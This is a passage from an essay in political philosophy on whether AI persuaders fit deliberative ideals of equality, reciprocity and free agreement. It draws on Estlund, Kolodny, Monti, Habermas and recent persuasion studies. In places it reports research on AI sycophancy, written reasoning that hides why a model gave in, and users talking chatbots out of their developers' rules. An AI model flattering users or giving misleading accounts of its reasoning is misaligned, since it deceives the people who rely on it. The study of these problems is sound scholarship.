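Estlund argues in *Political Quality* (2000) that political equality conflicts with political quality and that democrats should accept some inequality of influence to get better decisions. If equal influence were all we wanted, we could get it by voting without discussion or by tossing a coin. Most people object to the coin because they think discussion makes wise decisions more likely. But once discussion starts, people with good reasons gain more influence than people without them, and Estlund knows of no democratic theorist who regrets this.

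Estlund compares a debate in which one side speaks for sixty minutes and the other for fifty with a debate in which each side gets two minutes. The longer debate is unequal but probably teaches an onlooker far more. Insisting on equality can therefore hold everyone down to a low level, so that people understand the issues less well than they might. Estlund also rejects the idea that a gifted speaker takes something from the others, since nobody becomes less articulate because someone else is more so. He is right about articulateness, but a gifted speaker may still make it harder for others to get a hearing, because listeners have limited attention.

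Estlund gives two reasons for not simply letting the most capable take over. First, he allows no political inequality to rest on the claim that some people are wiser than others, because reasonable citizens can always dispute such claims. Second, people with much more influence than their neighbours tend to slant decisions their own way, sometimes without realising it. For the sake of argument, he grants egalitarians a strict version of this second worry, which he calls the Epistemic Difference Principle: no departure from equality produces better decisions unless *everyone's* input rises. Méndez (2014) argues in a draft paper, *Equal Opportunity and Good Democratic Outcomes*, that better outcomes require some participants to have more influence than others, which comes closer to what Estlund's first reason rules out.

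Estlund measures input in money and warns that his conclusions may not extend to political resources that behave differently. Miriam's talent does, because she can't hand part of it to the woman at the back. An AI is more like money, because the council can buy it, multiply it and share it out. So the strict principle fits the AI fairly well, and under it the organisers did something wrong, because they added an enormous amount of input on one side and left the other members' input unchanged. They can't defend this by saying that the AI is wiser than the members, because reasonable citizens can dispute that too. But if the AI also helped every member research and prepare their own case, everyone's input would rise, and Estlund would have reason to welcome it.

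The philosopher Niko Kolodny cares less about the quality of decisions than about rank. In *Rule Over None II* (2014), he argues that democracy matters because it is part of a society in which people relate as social equals rather than as superiors and inferiors. He denies that it is justified by giving people what they want or making them self-governing. He holds that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say, which he interprets as an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. In *Replies*, part of a later exchange, he suggests two remedies for social structures that place some people below others. Society could give people equal influence over those structures, or change them so that they give nobody greater power, authority or unmerited regard.

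Winning one debate doesn't make Miriam anyone's superior. But if the town votes with her every year and people begin to defer to her because she is Miriam, she may acquire the kind of authority that worries Kolodny. An AI has no rank in the town. If social inferiority is a relation between people, being out-argued by software doesn't make anyone inferior, except perhaps to whoever directs the software. So an account based on rank could give us more reason to worry about Miriam than about the AI. I think this is better seen as evidence that rank isn't the only thing at stake than as reassurance about the AI.

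Some critics think concerns about rank can't justify the demand for an equal say, even among people. *Democracy and Social Equality* argues from a series of cases that political and social inequality may each exist without the other. *Social Equality and Democratic Authority* finds that neither of two defences of an equal say succeeds alone. One defence draws an analogy with personal relationships in which people share authority, and the other relies on a basic judgement that unequal power is objectionable. If these critics are right, an AI might be objectionable even though it outranks nobody.

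### Who gets to sound reasonable

All these theorists treat skill in argument as a fairly innocent advantage, but Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young did not. Sanders (1997) begins her critique by admitting that opposing deliberation seems irrational, since deliberation promises to settle conflicts by giving reasons. According to Scudder (2015), Sanders and Young both hold that a forum that permits only rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, and excludes groups who communicate in other ways, such as emotional speech or rhetoric. In essays and a book between 1996 and 2000, Young wanted deliberation to make room for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. Sanders proposed testimony, in which people share their own perspective without first having to turn it into a case for the common good.

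Their criticism casts doubt on a common defense of Miriam's influence. According to *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation*, deliberative democrats typically want each speaker's influence to be proportionate to the strength of the reasons they give. By that standard, Miriam's influence is fair if her reasons are good. But her listeners have to judge how strong her reasons are, and Sanders and Young would expect her composure, vocabulary and accent to sway them. The shop worker who shakes when he speaks may have equally strong reasons and get much less credit for them.

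The AI has no accent or schooling, but it writes the calm, informed prose that the theorists' critics think already gets too much credit. It would worsen the shop worker's disadvantage if it argued against him, but as his assistant it could reduce that disadvantage by helping him say what he means in a form others will take seriously. Young might object that this would teach him to sound like Miriam.

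Hackenburg's experiments give some evidence on whether allowing a wider range of speech would help people compete with an AI. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI still beat them by 6.0 percentage points. In the charity experiment, people also rated the AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers. Allowing testimony may be fairer, but it probably won't be enough to offset an AI's advantage. The experiments are an imperfect test of what Sanders and Young proposed, because the persuaders were strangers arguing set positions, while Sanders wanted people to hear their neighbours speak about their own lives.

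The table gives each account's verdict on Miriam and on the AI that the organisers supplied.

| What deliberators need equally | Miriam | AI arguing for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Standing to speak and be heard | Acceptable | Acceptable, unless it crowds out other members |
| Opportunity, including resources | Acceptable, unless we count expensive training | Unacceptable unless the other side has one too |
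| Capability above a threshold | Acceptable if everyone can still take part effectively | Same test, probably harder to meet |
| Actual influence | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Actual influence, as a limit on the state | Acceptable | Unacceptable if the state brings it in |
| No particular influence, only a fair source for it | Acceptable if wealth is fairly distributed | Depends on who supplies it and how |
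| Social rank | Acceptable unless people come to defer to her | Acceptable in itself, but perhaps not its owner |
| Input that rises for everyone | Acceptable | Unacceptable unless it helps every member |
| A hearing that doesn't depend on sounding educated | Unacceptable | Unacceptable as an opponent, perhaps good as an assistant |

Only strict equality of influence and the view of Sanders and Young clearly count against both Miriam and the AI. Bare equality of standing permits both. The accounts that treat them differently do so because of where the AI came from, whom it serves, or what the council owes Miriam but not software, rather than because the AI is more skilful. So a deliberative democrat who wants to exclude the AI for arguing too well has to explain why Miriam may stay, since the only accounts here that count against skill also count against hers.

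One could reply that the difference in degree is large enough to become a difference in kind. The conversion figures help show how large it is now.

### A thousand opponents

Of every 1,000 people who opposed a policy in Hackenburg's experiments, 480 supported it after a conversation with the AI, compared with 240 to 340 after a conversation with a person, depending on the group of human persuaders. After statistical adjustment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate AI's advantage over the human persuaders at 16.5 percentage points, or 165 people per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 129 to 201). Some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, so the difference between AI and humans is more informative than the 480.

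Everyone argued for the same policies, so the difference in persuasion must come from something about the persuader, not the merits of the policies. The AI may have given listeners more of the good reasons for those policies, in which case the ideal of influence in proportion to reasons still partly holds. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so the ideal can't fully hold.

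The difference is large enough to change decisions. If the same rates held in the town assembly, with its 100 opponents and 30 supporters, and no supporters changed sides, the AI would win the vote by 78 to 52. The most successful human group would lose by 64 to 66, and the least successful by 54 to 76. At these rates, an AI could carry a proposal that started with about 4% support, whereas the human groups would need between 24% and 34%. I wouldn't trust the 4% figure in practice, because the opponents of such an unpopular proposal are probably more determined than those of the policies in the study.

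An AI can also hold 14-minute conversations with all 1,000 opponents at once, while a person would need about 233 hours, or nearly six working weeks, to talk with them one by one. Miriam can reach everyone at once by standing up and speaking, but then she can't answer each person's particular worry.

The experiments show unequal influence in Dworkin's sense, at least over the opinions people report just after a conversation. They don't show that anyone lacked a fair opportunity, because the humans had preparation time, prizes and their choice of topic. They also didn't involve an assembly, where opponents of closure who had just listened to the AI could ask a neighbour for the counter-arguments. Those conversations might or might not shrink the effect a good deal.

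Only about 14% of the AI's average effect remained after five to ten months. We can't tell from the average how many of the 480 had switched back. Most probably had, but the town might already have closed the streets by then.

### Is an argument a power over anyone?

Defenders of the AI can reply that these numbers are irrelevant because equality matters only for things like votes, money and office, which let one person get a result whatever another person thinks. An argument works only if the listener accepts it, and 520 of the 1,000 opponents didn't. On this view, we have no more reason to equalize the ability to persuade than the ability to do arithmetic.

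There is a lot of truth in this. It explains why almost nobody resents a neighbour who changes their mind with a good point, and why the town would be wrong to silence Miriam. But it covers only the arguer and the person convinced. Suppose the AI wins the vote 78 to 52. The 52 weren't convinced by its arguments, and thousands of residents outside the assembly never heard them, yet all of them will have to leave their cars at home. The political philosopher Daniel Viehoff defines political power as the opportunity to influence decisions that bind a group's members. By that definition, a reliable ability to change votes is political power over everyone the vote binds.

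The defenders can answer that the 48 converts have this power and the AI doesn't, because the converts made up their own minds and cast their own votes. I find this convincing as long as their votes depend on the reasons for closure. It is much less convincing if the AI could have won 48 votes for keeping the cars just as easily, because then the result depends on which side somebody asked it to take. The experiments didn't establish whether the AI could have done this, so how much power it had remains uncertain.

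Estlund is more accurate than these defenders when he calls rational persuasion "one kind of unequal influence", and one we have good reason to allow. On his account, persuasion is still a form of inequality, and those who benefit from it need a justification. *Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?* defends the common intuition that unequal distributions of power carry a special burden of justification. The usual justification for unequal persuasive influence is that better reasons should count for more.

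This justification covers only part of the AI's advantage, because its lead over the coached debaters vanished when it could no longer deliver more material than they did in the same time. Democrats already regulate that kind of advantage without thinking that speeches coerce anybody. The three-minute rule is meant to keep people with more to say, or more confidence in saying it, from using up the meeting. A similar rule for the AI would limit how much it says without restricting its reasons.

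But the rule wouldn't make the AI equal to ordinary members. The coached debaters moved people by 9.7 percentage points and the random laypeople by 4.7, so an AI that ties with the debaters would still be about 5 points ahead of the average member. This remaining advantage seems similar to Miriam's, and someone who lets Miriam speak because arguments aren't power over people has no obvious ground for objecting to the AI's.

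### A speaker who isn't a citizen

Miriam also differs from the AI in that she lives there. Every account in this section is about equality *among citizens*, and the AI isn't one. *When is Deliberation Democratic?* says that powers such as voting and petitioning are democratic when the people affected by collective decisions have them and can use them equally. The closure will affect Miriam's walk to the shops, but it won't affect the AI. So the AI has no claim to an equal voice, or to any voice.

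This makes it easier to restrict the AI than to restrict Miriam. Nobody wrongs it by switching it off. The only people who could lose are the members who would have learned something from it, and possibly a citizen who had chosen it to speak for her. Assemblies already treat expert witnesses similarly. An engineer may present evidence on traffic but has no vote and no right to join the discussion, and the organisers are responsible for ensuring that the experts don't all come from one side.

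However, norms of equality still bear on AI. The AI has no claims itself, but it changes the relations between people who do. A member who opposed the closure can say to one who supported it, "You had that thing arguing for you and I didn't." This is an ordinary complaint by one citizen about another's advantage, and pointing out that the AI isn't a citizen doesn't answer it.

The complaint is harder to state if the AI takes nobody's side. Suppose it studies the evidence, arrives at a view and argues for that view to all 130 members. Its arguments would still help members who already held the view, but nobody chose or paid for that advantage. If the AI were persuasive enough, the members would have roughly equal influence, because each would have very little compared with the AI.

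Dworkin saw a version of this problem long before AI could argue. He pointed out that we have to compare private citizens' political power both with each other's and with that of the people who govern, because citizens of a dictatorship are equal in having none. He still thought officials could have more influence than voters, because on questions of principle we want them to lead public opinion and not merely follow it. But representatives have to face voters at the next election, and Estlund likewise allows some officials more power when a democratic process has authorised their position.

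An assembly could do something similar with an AI by voting on whether to admit it, on what terms, and whether to keep it for the next session. The members would then have authorised the AI's influence, which they have never needed to do for Miriam's. This would work only if they kept the AI out of the debate about its own future, since its superior skill at arguing could otherwise sway the vote.

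## Can an AI be a reciprocal partner in argument?

Suppose the town assembly votes to admit the AI. A locksmith called Tomasz tells it that he opposes the closure, because people who lock themselves out at night need him to drive in with his tools. The AI replies that the plan could exempt emergency trades, and names a town that did this successfully. Tomasz may wonder whether this is the same kind of exchange he would have with Miriam.

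Gutmann and Thompson's idea of reciprocity covers several things that usually go together in a person but may come apart in a machine:

- *Offering acceptable reasons.* The AI gives Tomasz reasons that he can understand and might accept, given what he cares about.
- *Answerability.* If the town it named never exempted anyone, somebody has to answer to Tomasz for the mistake.
- *Openness.* If Tomasz points out that he often can't tell which jobs are emergencies until he arrives, his point can change the AI's position.

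### Offering reasons

Present systems do well at offering acceptable reasons. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports 1,320 discussions in which five AI agents debated a topic from a real citizens' assembly. An automated measure scored each discussion on qualities such as justification, respect and engagement with other speakers. The AI groups averaged 2.94 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the human participants in Europolis, a European deliberative poll, averaged 2.98. The AI scores also varied much less, so an AI is less likely than a citizen to be rude or incoherent.

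The measure covers how the agents talked, not whether what they said was true, and the people in Hackenburg's experiments could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims. If Tomasz can't check the example of the other town, he can understand the reason he has been given but can't assess it.

An argument for exempting locksmiths is equally good whether a person or an AI wrote it, whatever goes on inside the AI. A critic who thinks AI can't reciprocate must mean more by "reciprocate" than offering good arguments.

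### Monti's case against chatbots as partners

Habermas wrote nothing substantial about generative AI, but the philosopher Paolo Monti has applied Habermas's ideas to language models. In *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024), Monti described the models as authors that take part in public discussion without being responsible for it. He partly revised this position in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives the fuller argument.

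The argument relies on what Habermas called the lifeworld, the shared world that people mostly take for granted when they talk. It includes the places they know, their relationships, and an unspoken sense of what is fair, rude or worth worrying about. When the councillor proposed ending the evening service on the number 12 bus, nobody had to tell her what waiting for a bus in the dark is like.

Monti's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

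1. People who claim that something is true, right or sincerely meant rely on three relations: to the natural world, to other people, and to their own inner life.
2. Chatbots have none of these relations. They produce text from statistical patterns in what people have written, so their claims are derived from other people's.
3. Chatbots can therefore perform communication without being fully competent at it, because full competence includes those relations.
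4. Communicative agents can also question the norms they act on and change them in response to reasons. Chatbots can't do this with the rules their developers set, which users often never see.
5. Chatbots are therefore not communicative agents. Monti calls them "linguistic machines", because they can speak impressively without having the agency that normally goes with speech.

Habermas held that people can't justify shared norms alone in their heads and have to actually discuss them with others. Monti thinks that a person who revises their values while talking to a chatbot is still doing it alone, because nobody on the other side is revising anything. If Monti is right, Tomasz is reasoning alone when the AI gets him to reconsider what he values.

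### Testing the premises

To test these premises, suppose an AI had made the councillor's claim that hardly anyone rides the late bus and the town should stop running it.

A resident can challenge the truth of an AI's claim about bus passenger numbers. Monti says that a chatbot can't verify its claims because it has no direct access to the natural world. This objection was stronger against systems that could only generate text. An AI that can search the web and query databases could look up the passenger figures, and a councillor making the same claim may never have ridden the bus either. Most of what citizens believe about public policy comes from documents and other people. If "access" means conscious experience of the bus, the AI may well lack it, but it's hard to see why anyone needs that to be right about passenger numbers.

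The nurse can challenge the rightness of the AI's claim. Here Monti's premise is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. The AI doesn't live in the town, pay its taxes or owe the nurse anything as a neighbour. It can say that leaving her stranded is unfair, and she can assess that on its merits. But the councillor, in saying the same thing, also takes up a position towards the nurse, who can remind her of it next time they meet.

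The AI has no place in any community that could hold it to its word, and this matters more than its not living in the town. A visiting engineer doesn't live there either, but she can commit herself to what she says, and her colleagues will think less of her if she misleads people.

People can also challenge an AI's sincerity, which is the most contested part of the argument. In 2024 Monti wrote that language models' claims about feelings don't reflect "any subjective state we know of". In 2026 he writes, less cautiously, that the models have no internal subjective states. The 2024 version is easier to defend, because philosophers and scientists disagree about what would count as evidence either way. Monti doesn't need either statement, since he thinks people vindicate a claim to sincerity by acting consistently with it, and he pointed out in 2024 that a chatbot has no actions beyond its writing.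 But systems that send messages and run code do act, so people can now compare some of what an AI says with what it does.

The premise about competence is contested too. Monti borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is knowing a language, and performance, which is using it on particular occasions. He argues that language models have a good command of the form of language but can't use it to achieve things with other people, because their language, unlike that of humans, isn't integrated with the rest of thought. He also notes that they learned from text, whereas children learn from conversations connected to what they see and touch. This shows that models acquired their abilities differently. Showing that the abilities are inferior needs a separate argument, and people who think that understanding consists in what a system can do will not accept it.

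The premise about norms doesn't depend on any claim about whether an AI has an inner life. Monti gives the example of a chatbot whose developers have banned certain words, and says it can't use the words, contest the ban or revise it. This overstates the case, since users sometimes talk chatbots out of following their developers' rules, and a chatbot can usually give objections to a rule when asked. But however good the objections are, it can't permanently change the rule. A press officer can't change her employer's position either, though she can resign.

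A system that rewrote its own rules whenever an argument seemed convincing would come closer to being Monti's communicative agent. But few assemblies would want a system whose rules anyone could change with a convincing argument.

| Monti's premise | Does it depend on a contested view of minds? | How well it fits present systems |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the natural world | Only if access requires conscious experience | Poorly, if they can look things up |
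| No place among the people addressed | No | Well |
| No inner life to be sincere about | Yes | Unsettled |
| Performance without competence | Yes, about what understanding is | Unsettled |
| No power to revise developers' rules | No | Mostly well |

The two strongest premises, about social position and control, are enough to show that an AI can't be answerable in the way a citizen is. It can answer Tomasz's question at midnight, and more fully than Miriam would, but it loses nothing if the answer is wrong.

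### Who answers for an AI's claims

Monti proposes that people answer for the AI. He draws on Habermas's remarks on animals, which take part in human life but cannot bear responsibility, so humans bear it instead. Similarly, he says, people can act as "moral proxies" for AI text by standing behind its claims. They must disclose that an AI wrote the text and who brought it into the discussion, and be ready to respond when someone challenges it. He thinks disclosure matters even more in formal political procedures, where legitimacy depends on citizens being co-authors of the law.

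This works well if an assembly member reads out a paragraph that an AI helped her write, because she has adopted its claims and her neighbours can question her about them. It works less well for an AI interlocutor that chats privately with 130 members. Nobody reads its messages before they arrive, so the council would have to vouch in advance for whatever it might write. Monti spreads the responsibility among the company's owners, developers, users and people who share the text, and would decide case by case who played the decisive role. Under that approach, it could take Tomasz a long time to find out which of them owes him an explanation.

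Monti would like a chatbot to explain a statement by showing which training sources most influenced it, and not just by producing text that resembles an explanation. He thinks this would at least treat the user as someone who is owed reasons, but would still fall short of reciprocity. In practice, a model's written reasoning can also be misleading about why it gave an answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) concludes that reasoning in writing makes models less likely to give in to users, but also masks the cases where they still do.

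### Whether models change position for good reasons

Openness to reasons can fail in two ways. A speaker might never change position, or might change it whenever someone pushes.

An AI instructed to argue for one side fails in the first way. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI had to argue for a set statement, so no objection from a participant could have changed its side. It might grant the objection and produce another argument. The human persuaders couldn't change sides either, and nor can a barrister in court. But an assembly member who argues this way throughout an assembly isn't deliberating, even if she is polite.

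An AI without a side to defend is more likely to fail in the second way, which researchers call sycophancy: roughly, agreeing with the user more than the evidence warrants. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested for this by pressing wrong answers on models that handle images as well as text. On average, models went along with a wrong answer 57.9% of the time when someone simply stated it, 45.1% when it was attributed to an authority, and 39.8% when the user appealed to what other people thought. A bare assertion, with no reason given, therefore worked better than either kind of pressure.

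Some other results are more encouraging. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* also reports that models switched more often when their original answer was wrong, although they abandoned some correct answers too. Written reasoning protected correct answers better than incorrect ones. In its review of earlier work, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models and those trained to reason are harder to persuade. A model that is hard to persuade isn't necessarily open to reasons, but it is less likely to give way to a mere assertion.

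The standard account of how far evidence should move a belief is Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, so the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour, and a user disagrees. If users like this one are twice as likely to disagree when the model is wrong as when it is right, the odds fall to 2 to 1. The model should then lower its confidence to 67% but keep its answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises work by Atwell and colleagues (2025), who found that models move further towards users' beliefs than this kind of calculation justifies.

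*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) acknowledges that in a real conversation nobody knows the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one claim over another. It also finds that a model uses some of the same components to give in to users and to make good use of new information. Developers who stop an AI from flattering Tomasz could therefore also make it less responsive when he has a good point.

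Political and moral questions often have no correct answer, so it's harder to tell when a model has yielded too easily. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models' stances on political questions flipped when researchers gave them arguments for the other side. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar effect on other divisive questions, and the content of the arguments consistently explained the change across different numbers of arguments and ways of presenting them. This is some evidence that models respond to reasons and not only to pressure. It also means that whoever supplies the arguments can largely choose the answer.

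Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, examined more closely how arguments change a model's position. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and had each model choose a position on a seven-point scale. They then reminded the model of its choice, showed it an argument for a different position, and asked again. Models typically moved 30 to 50% of the way toward the argument's position if it was one or two points from their own, but only 7 to 24% of the way if it was four or more points away.

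The models seem to have discounted distant views largely for being distant, rather than for having worse arguments. Wang and Koch had a Claude model rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity, without knowing how distant each position was. Adjusting for these ratings and for length and tone changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3 to 19%. However, the AI judge may share the blind spots of the models it is judging.

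Wang and Koch, who modelled their study on classic experiments on human attitudes, found that AI models, like people, are moved more easily by views close to their own. This is awkward for an AI in an assembly, because a committed opponent, who probably has the objections it most needs to hear, moves it least. Models also gave identical views more weight when told that the views were their own earlier judgements. The more capable models could hold out against a majority of other AI agents, but gave in when all the others disagreed with them. Who holds a view and how many hold it can be evidence on factual matters, but are not otherwise reasons to think it right.

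### Comparing models with people who have deliberated

These experiments examine one model and one argument at a time. Francesco Veri and his colleagues instead ask whether models reason about an issue as people do after deliberating on it. *Triage against the Machine*, a project description from ZDA, a Swiss centre for research on democracy, divides this ability into "reciprocity of reasons", which is identifying together which reasons are relevant, and "reflectivity of reasons", which is using those reasons in the decision.

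Their measure is the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue, such as "Disabled residents need to reach the shops by car", and then rank a handful of policies. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their policy rankings correlate, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The index rewards pairs for whom the two figures match. As Flechtner gives the formula:

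$$DRI = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum |\rho_C - \rho_P|$$

Here $\rho_C$ is a pair's correlation on the statements, $\rho_P$ is their correlation on the policies, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. An invented group of three members shows how it works.

| Pair | Statements | Policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha and Ben | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Asha and Carol | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Carol | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

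The gaps add up to 0.9, so the index is 1 − (2/3 × 0.9) = 0.4. Asha and Carol disagree about almost everything but score fairly well, because their disagreement about policy follows from their disagreement about what matters. Ben and Carol score worst, because they support similar policies without sharing reasons for them. Agreement alone therefore doesn't raise the index, which suits a theory in which lasting disagreement is expected.

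Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025) gave 54 language models the surveys from 24 real deliberations and compared their answers with those of 526 people who had taken part. The models' average score was 0.18 and the people's was 0.34. People did better in 19 of the 24 cases, but they consistently outperformed only 23 of the 54 models. The other 31 were about level with them on average. Newer models and those trained to reason weren't reliably better. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a forthcoming chapter in which Veri and Kreia Umbelino also examine whether models can weigh trade-offs and anticipate counterarguments as human deliberators do.

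This is an uneven comparison, because the people had deliberated and the models had only the survey. It shows that most models didn't already have the understanding that people reach by talking, but not how the models would have responded to the discussion.

Flechtner's five-agent discussions are a more direct test, since the agents completed the survey before and after they talked. The full study used 12 assembly topics and 11 combinations of models from late 2025. Of its 1,980 runs, 660 had no discussion and served as a baseline. Even when their instructions spelled out the norms of deliberation, the AI groups raised their index by only about 0.03 compared with the baseline, while people in the corresponding assemblies gained about 0.10. The AI groups gained most on a concrete question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. They got worse on two topics where values matter more, Swiss healthcare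 reform and begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

The agents also had little to disagree about. Before the discussion, their answers were about a third as far apart as those of human participants. The agents' answers then moved slightly further apart as they talked, while people's moved closer together. Flechtner describes transcripts in which agents politely elaborated on different parts of a shared position and seldom defended incompatible ones. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) points to a similar weakness on a logic puzzle, using recordings of 500 human group discussions with 1,974 participants. In a real assembly, Tomasz and his neighbours would provide the disagreement the AI agents lacked.

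In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave each agent a set of values drawn from real participants' answers. The agents then started further apart than people do. After talking, they agreed more about the considerations but no more about the policies, and the index didn't improve. People in the same assemblies had come to agree more about both, especially the policies. Flechtner infers that the agents adjust their considerations to fit their preferences. The results don't establish this, because the agents' preferences may simply not have changed. In either case, the agents seem to have accepted each other's points without letting them affect their policy preferences.

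All of these agents were talking to other AI agents, and Flechtner limits his conclusion accordingly. He thinks models can be useful tools for people reasoning together, but that the evidence doesn't support treating them as deliberators in their own right.

### Books, pamphlets and testimony

Citizens have always taken reasons from sources that can't reciprocate. Thomas Paine published *Common Sense* anonymously in 1776, and few people would say his readers missed out on proper deliberation because they couldn't argue with him. A book can't revise its norms or give way to a good objection, so if these limits disqualify chatbots from public debate, they disqualify books too.

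Monti accepts much of this. He wrote in 2024 that AI systems "participate in discourse but not in communicative action", and that their contributions can help people understand one another. The systems can explain difficult ideas, summarise different perspectives or raise a point that everyone has neglected. They can also help people who are at a disadvantage in debate because of a disability or a lack of rhetorical training. But he objects to treating the AI as a peer.

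He might add that *Common Sense* was written by a person who had lived among the people he addressed and meant what he wrote. On Habermas's account, readers understand a text by working out what reasons its author could have given for it. Readers of AI text can only proceed as if it had such an author. How much this matters depends on the kind of text. An argument that emergency trades need an exemption loses little if nobody meant it, because Tomasz can check each step himself. But testimony depends on the person giving it. If a neighbour says that she once waited two hours on her doorstep for a locksmith, her account matters mostly because she was there. An AI that said the same thing about itself would be making it up. Even if chatbots can supply arguments as well as books do, they can't supply the personal testimony that Sanders wanted deliberation to include.

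A chatbot also differs from a pamphlet because it can reply. Colonists who had read *Common Sense* had to argue about it with each other, but a member who has read the AI's case can go on arguing with the AI and may never argue with a neighbour.

It also matters what happens when a citizen wins the argument. Gutmann and Thompson think people can accept losing a vote partly because they may persuade the winners later. If Tomasz convinces Miriam that locksmiths can't tell in advance which jobs are emergencies, she may repeat his point to other members and vote differently herself. If he convinces the AI, its concession will normally stay in his chat, and the AI may be making its original case to someone else at the same moment.

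## Is being convinced by a far better arguer still free agreement?

Suppose Tomasz's conversation ends differently. After twenty minutes on the tablet, he has run out of objections and now intends to vote for closing the town centre. Nobody threatened or paid him, and everything the AI told him was true.

Deliberative democrats expect an agreement like Tomasz's to express both reason and freedom. Habermas (1998) writes that agreement on a norm expresses people's reason, because they convince one another that the norm deserves recognition, and their freedom, because they see themselves as authors of the rules they live under. An agreement can meet one expectation without the other. Tomasz might have excellent reasons for his new view and still feel that the AI had made up his mind for him. Or he might feel sure that he had decided for himself, even though the AI could have talked him into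 either view.

### The freedom to say no

Habermas wrote of the "unforced force" of the better argument. Good arguments do exert a kind of force. Someone who has followed the proof that there is no largest prime number can't choose to keep believing in one. So free agreement can't require being able to believe whatever one likes, and Tomasz isn't unfree merely because he has run out of counterarguments.

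In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas used the term communicative freedom, borrowed from the legal theorist Klaus Günther, for a hearer's ability to say yes or no to a claim that a speaker makes in earnest. A hearer who says no can expect reasons from the speaker, and one who says yes commits to acting accordingly. This freedom exists only between people who want to reach an understanding and expect one another to take positions. If Monti is right that chatbots aren't communicative agents, Tomasz can say yes or no to the AI's claims, but he lacks the relationship that Habermas thought communicative freedom requires.

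People may also walk away from the argument. Habermas held that legal liberties entitle a person to drop out of a discussion and act without justifying it to anyone, so Tomasz may switch off the tablet and vote no without explaining why. Habermas thought citizens needed both this private freedom and the public freedom to make laws together, and he used the word "co-originality" for the idea that neither came first.

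"Unforced" rules out strategic uses of speech. Threats make it too costly to say no. Lies get a yes to something other than what is really on offer, and manipulation gets one by working around the hearer's judgement. None of this covers an honest argument that the hearer can't answer, so "unforced" needs a more exact meaning. There are at least three candidates:

- *No foul play.* Nobody used threats, bribes or deceit to get the agreement.
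- *Room to object.* The hearer could have contested the argument.
- *Decided on the merits.* The outcome depended on how good the case was, so a bad case would have failed.

When neighbours of similar ability argue, these conditions are usually met together, because people who have a chance to object tend to recognise bad arguments. An honest AI that argues far better than its listeners could meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

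### What honesty leaves open

Whether an AI that gives only true reasons passes the test of no foul play depends on what counts as manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulative output without mentioning intentions, as output that is likely to convince people by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making.

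AI may have outperformed humans because people use a mental shortcut, taking a long list of points as a sign of a strong case. If this is why Tomasz gave in, the AI may have manipulated him using only true statements, as a neighbour with a thick folder might also do.

Some evidence counts against other kinds of manipulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, giving models information about the person they were talking to never increased their persuasive effect by more than one percentage point, so they weren't relying much on personal weak spots. In the British experiments, AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so it's unlikely that AI was more persuasive because it sounded more confident.

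An AI can also mislead people by choosing which true things to tell each of them. Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that a campaigner who chooses which people see which arguments risks misleading them, even when every argument is rational persuasion. Suppose the AI tells Tomasz that emergency trades could have an exemption, and tells a mother that her children could play in a street with no vans in it. Each proposal may be feasible separately, but someone who heard both would ask how they fit together. People in 130 private chats don't hear what the AI promises the others, as they would at a public meeting.

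The test of room to object is harder to apply. Tomasz could type whatever he liked, and the people in Hackenburg's experiments could end the conversation after the second exchange. But contesting an argument also takes time and knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and argue back. Still, over the following months, the AI's effect shrank by no larger a proportion than the human persuaders' effect did. This is mildly reassuring, because opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend not to last, but it is only indirect evidence about how carefully people were thinking.

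Slower messages, a week at home and a talk with neighbours who oppose the closure would all give Tomasz more room, but they would help only if he could find the flaw in the argument, supposing there is one. A week to think it over didn't help the five-year-old whose father wanted to move house, because although she could still have said no, she had no way to find out whether no was the right answer. If an AI's understanding ever exceeded ours by that much, we would still learn very little from the test of room to object, however much time organisers gave people.

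### The better argument and the better arguer

Deciding on the merits means that the better argument wins, but people can easily mistake an arguer's skill for the strength of the argument. In Hackenburg's attitude experiments, every persuader defended the same ten positions, so the AI's lead of roughly five to eight percentage points reflects a difference between the persuaders rather than the positions.

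One reply is that the same position can have better and worse arguments for it. A tired neighbour might tell Tomasz only that closure will "be nicer", while the AI might give him accident figures, the effect on shop takings in similar towns and a plan for deliveries. The AI's case is fuller and may be a better argument, so Tomasz ought to find it more convincing.

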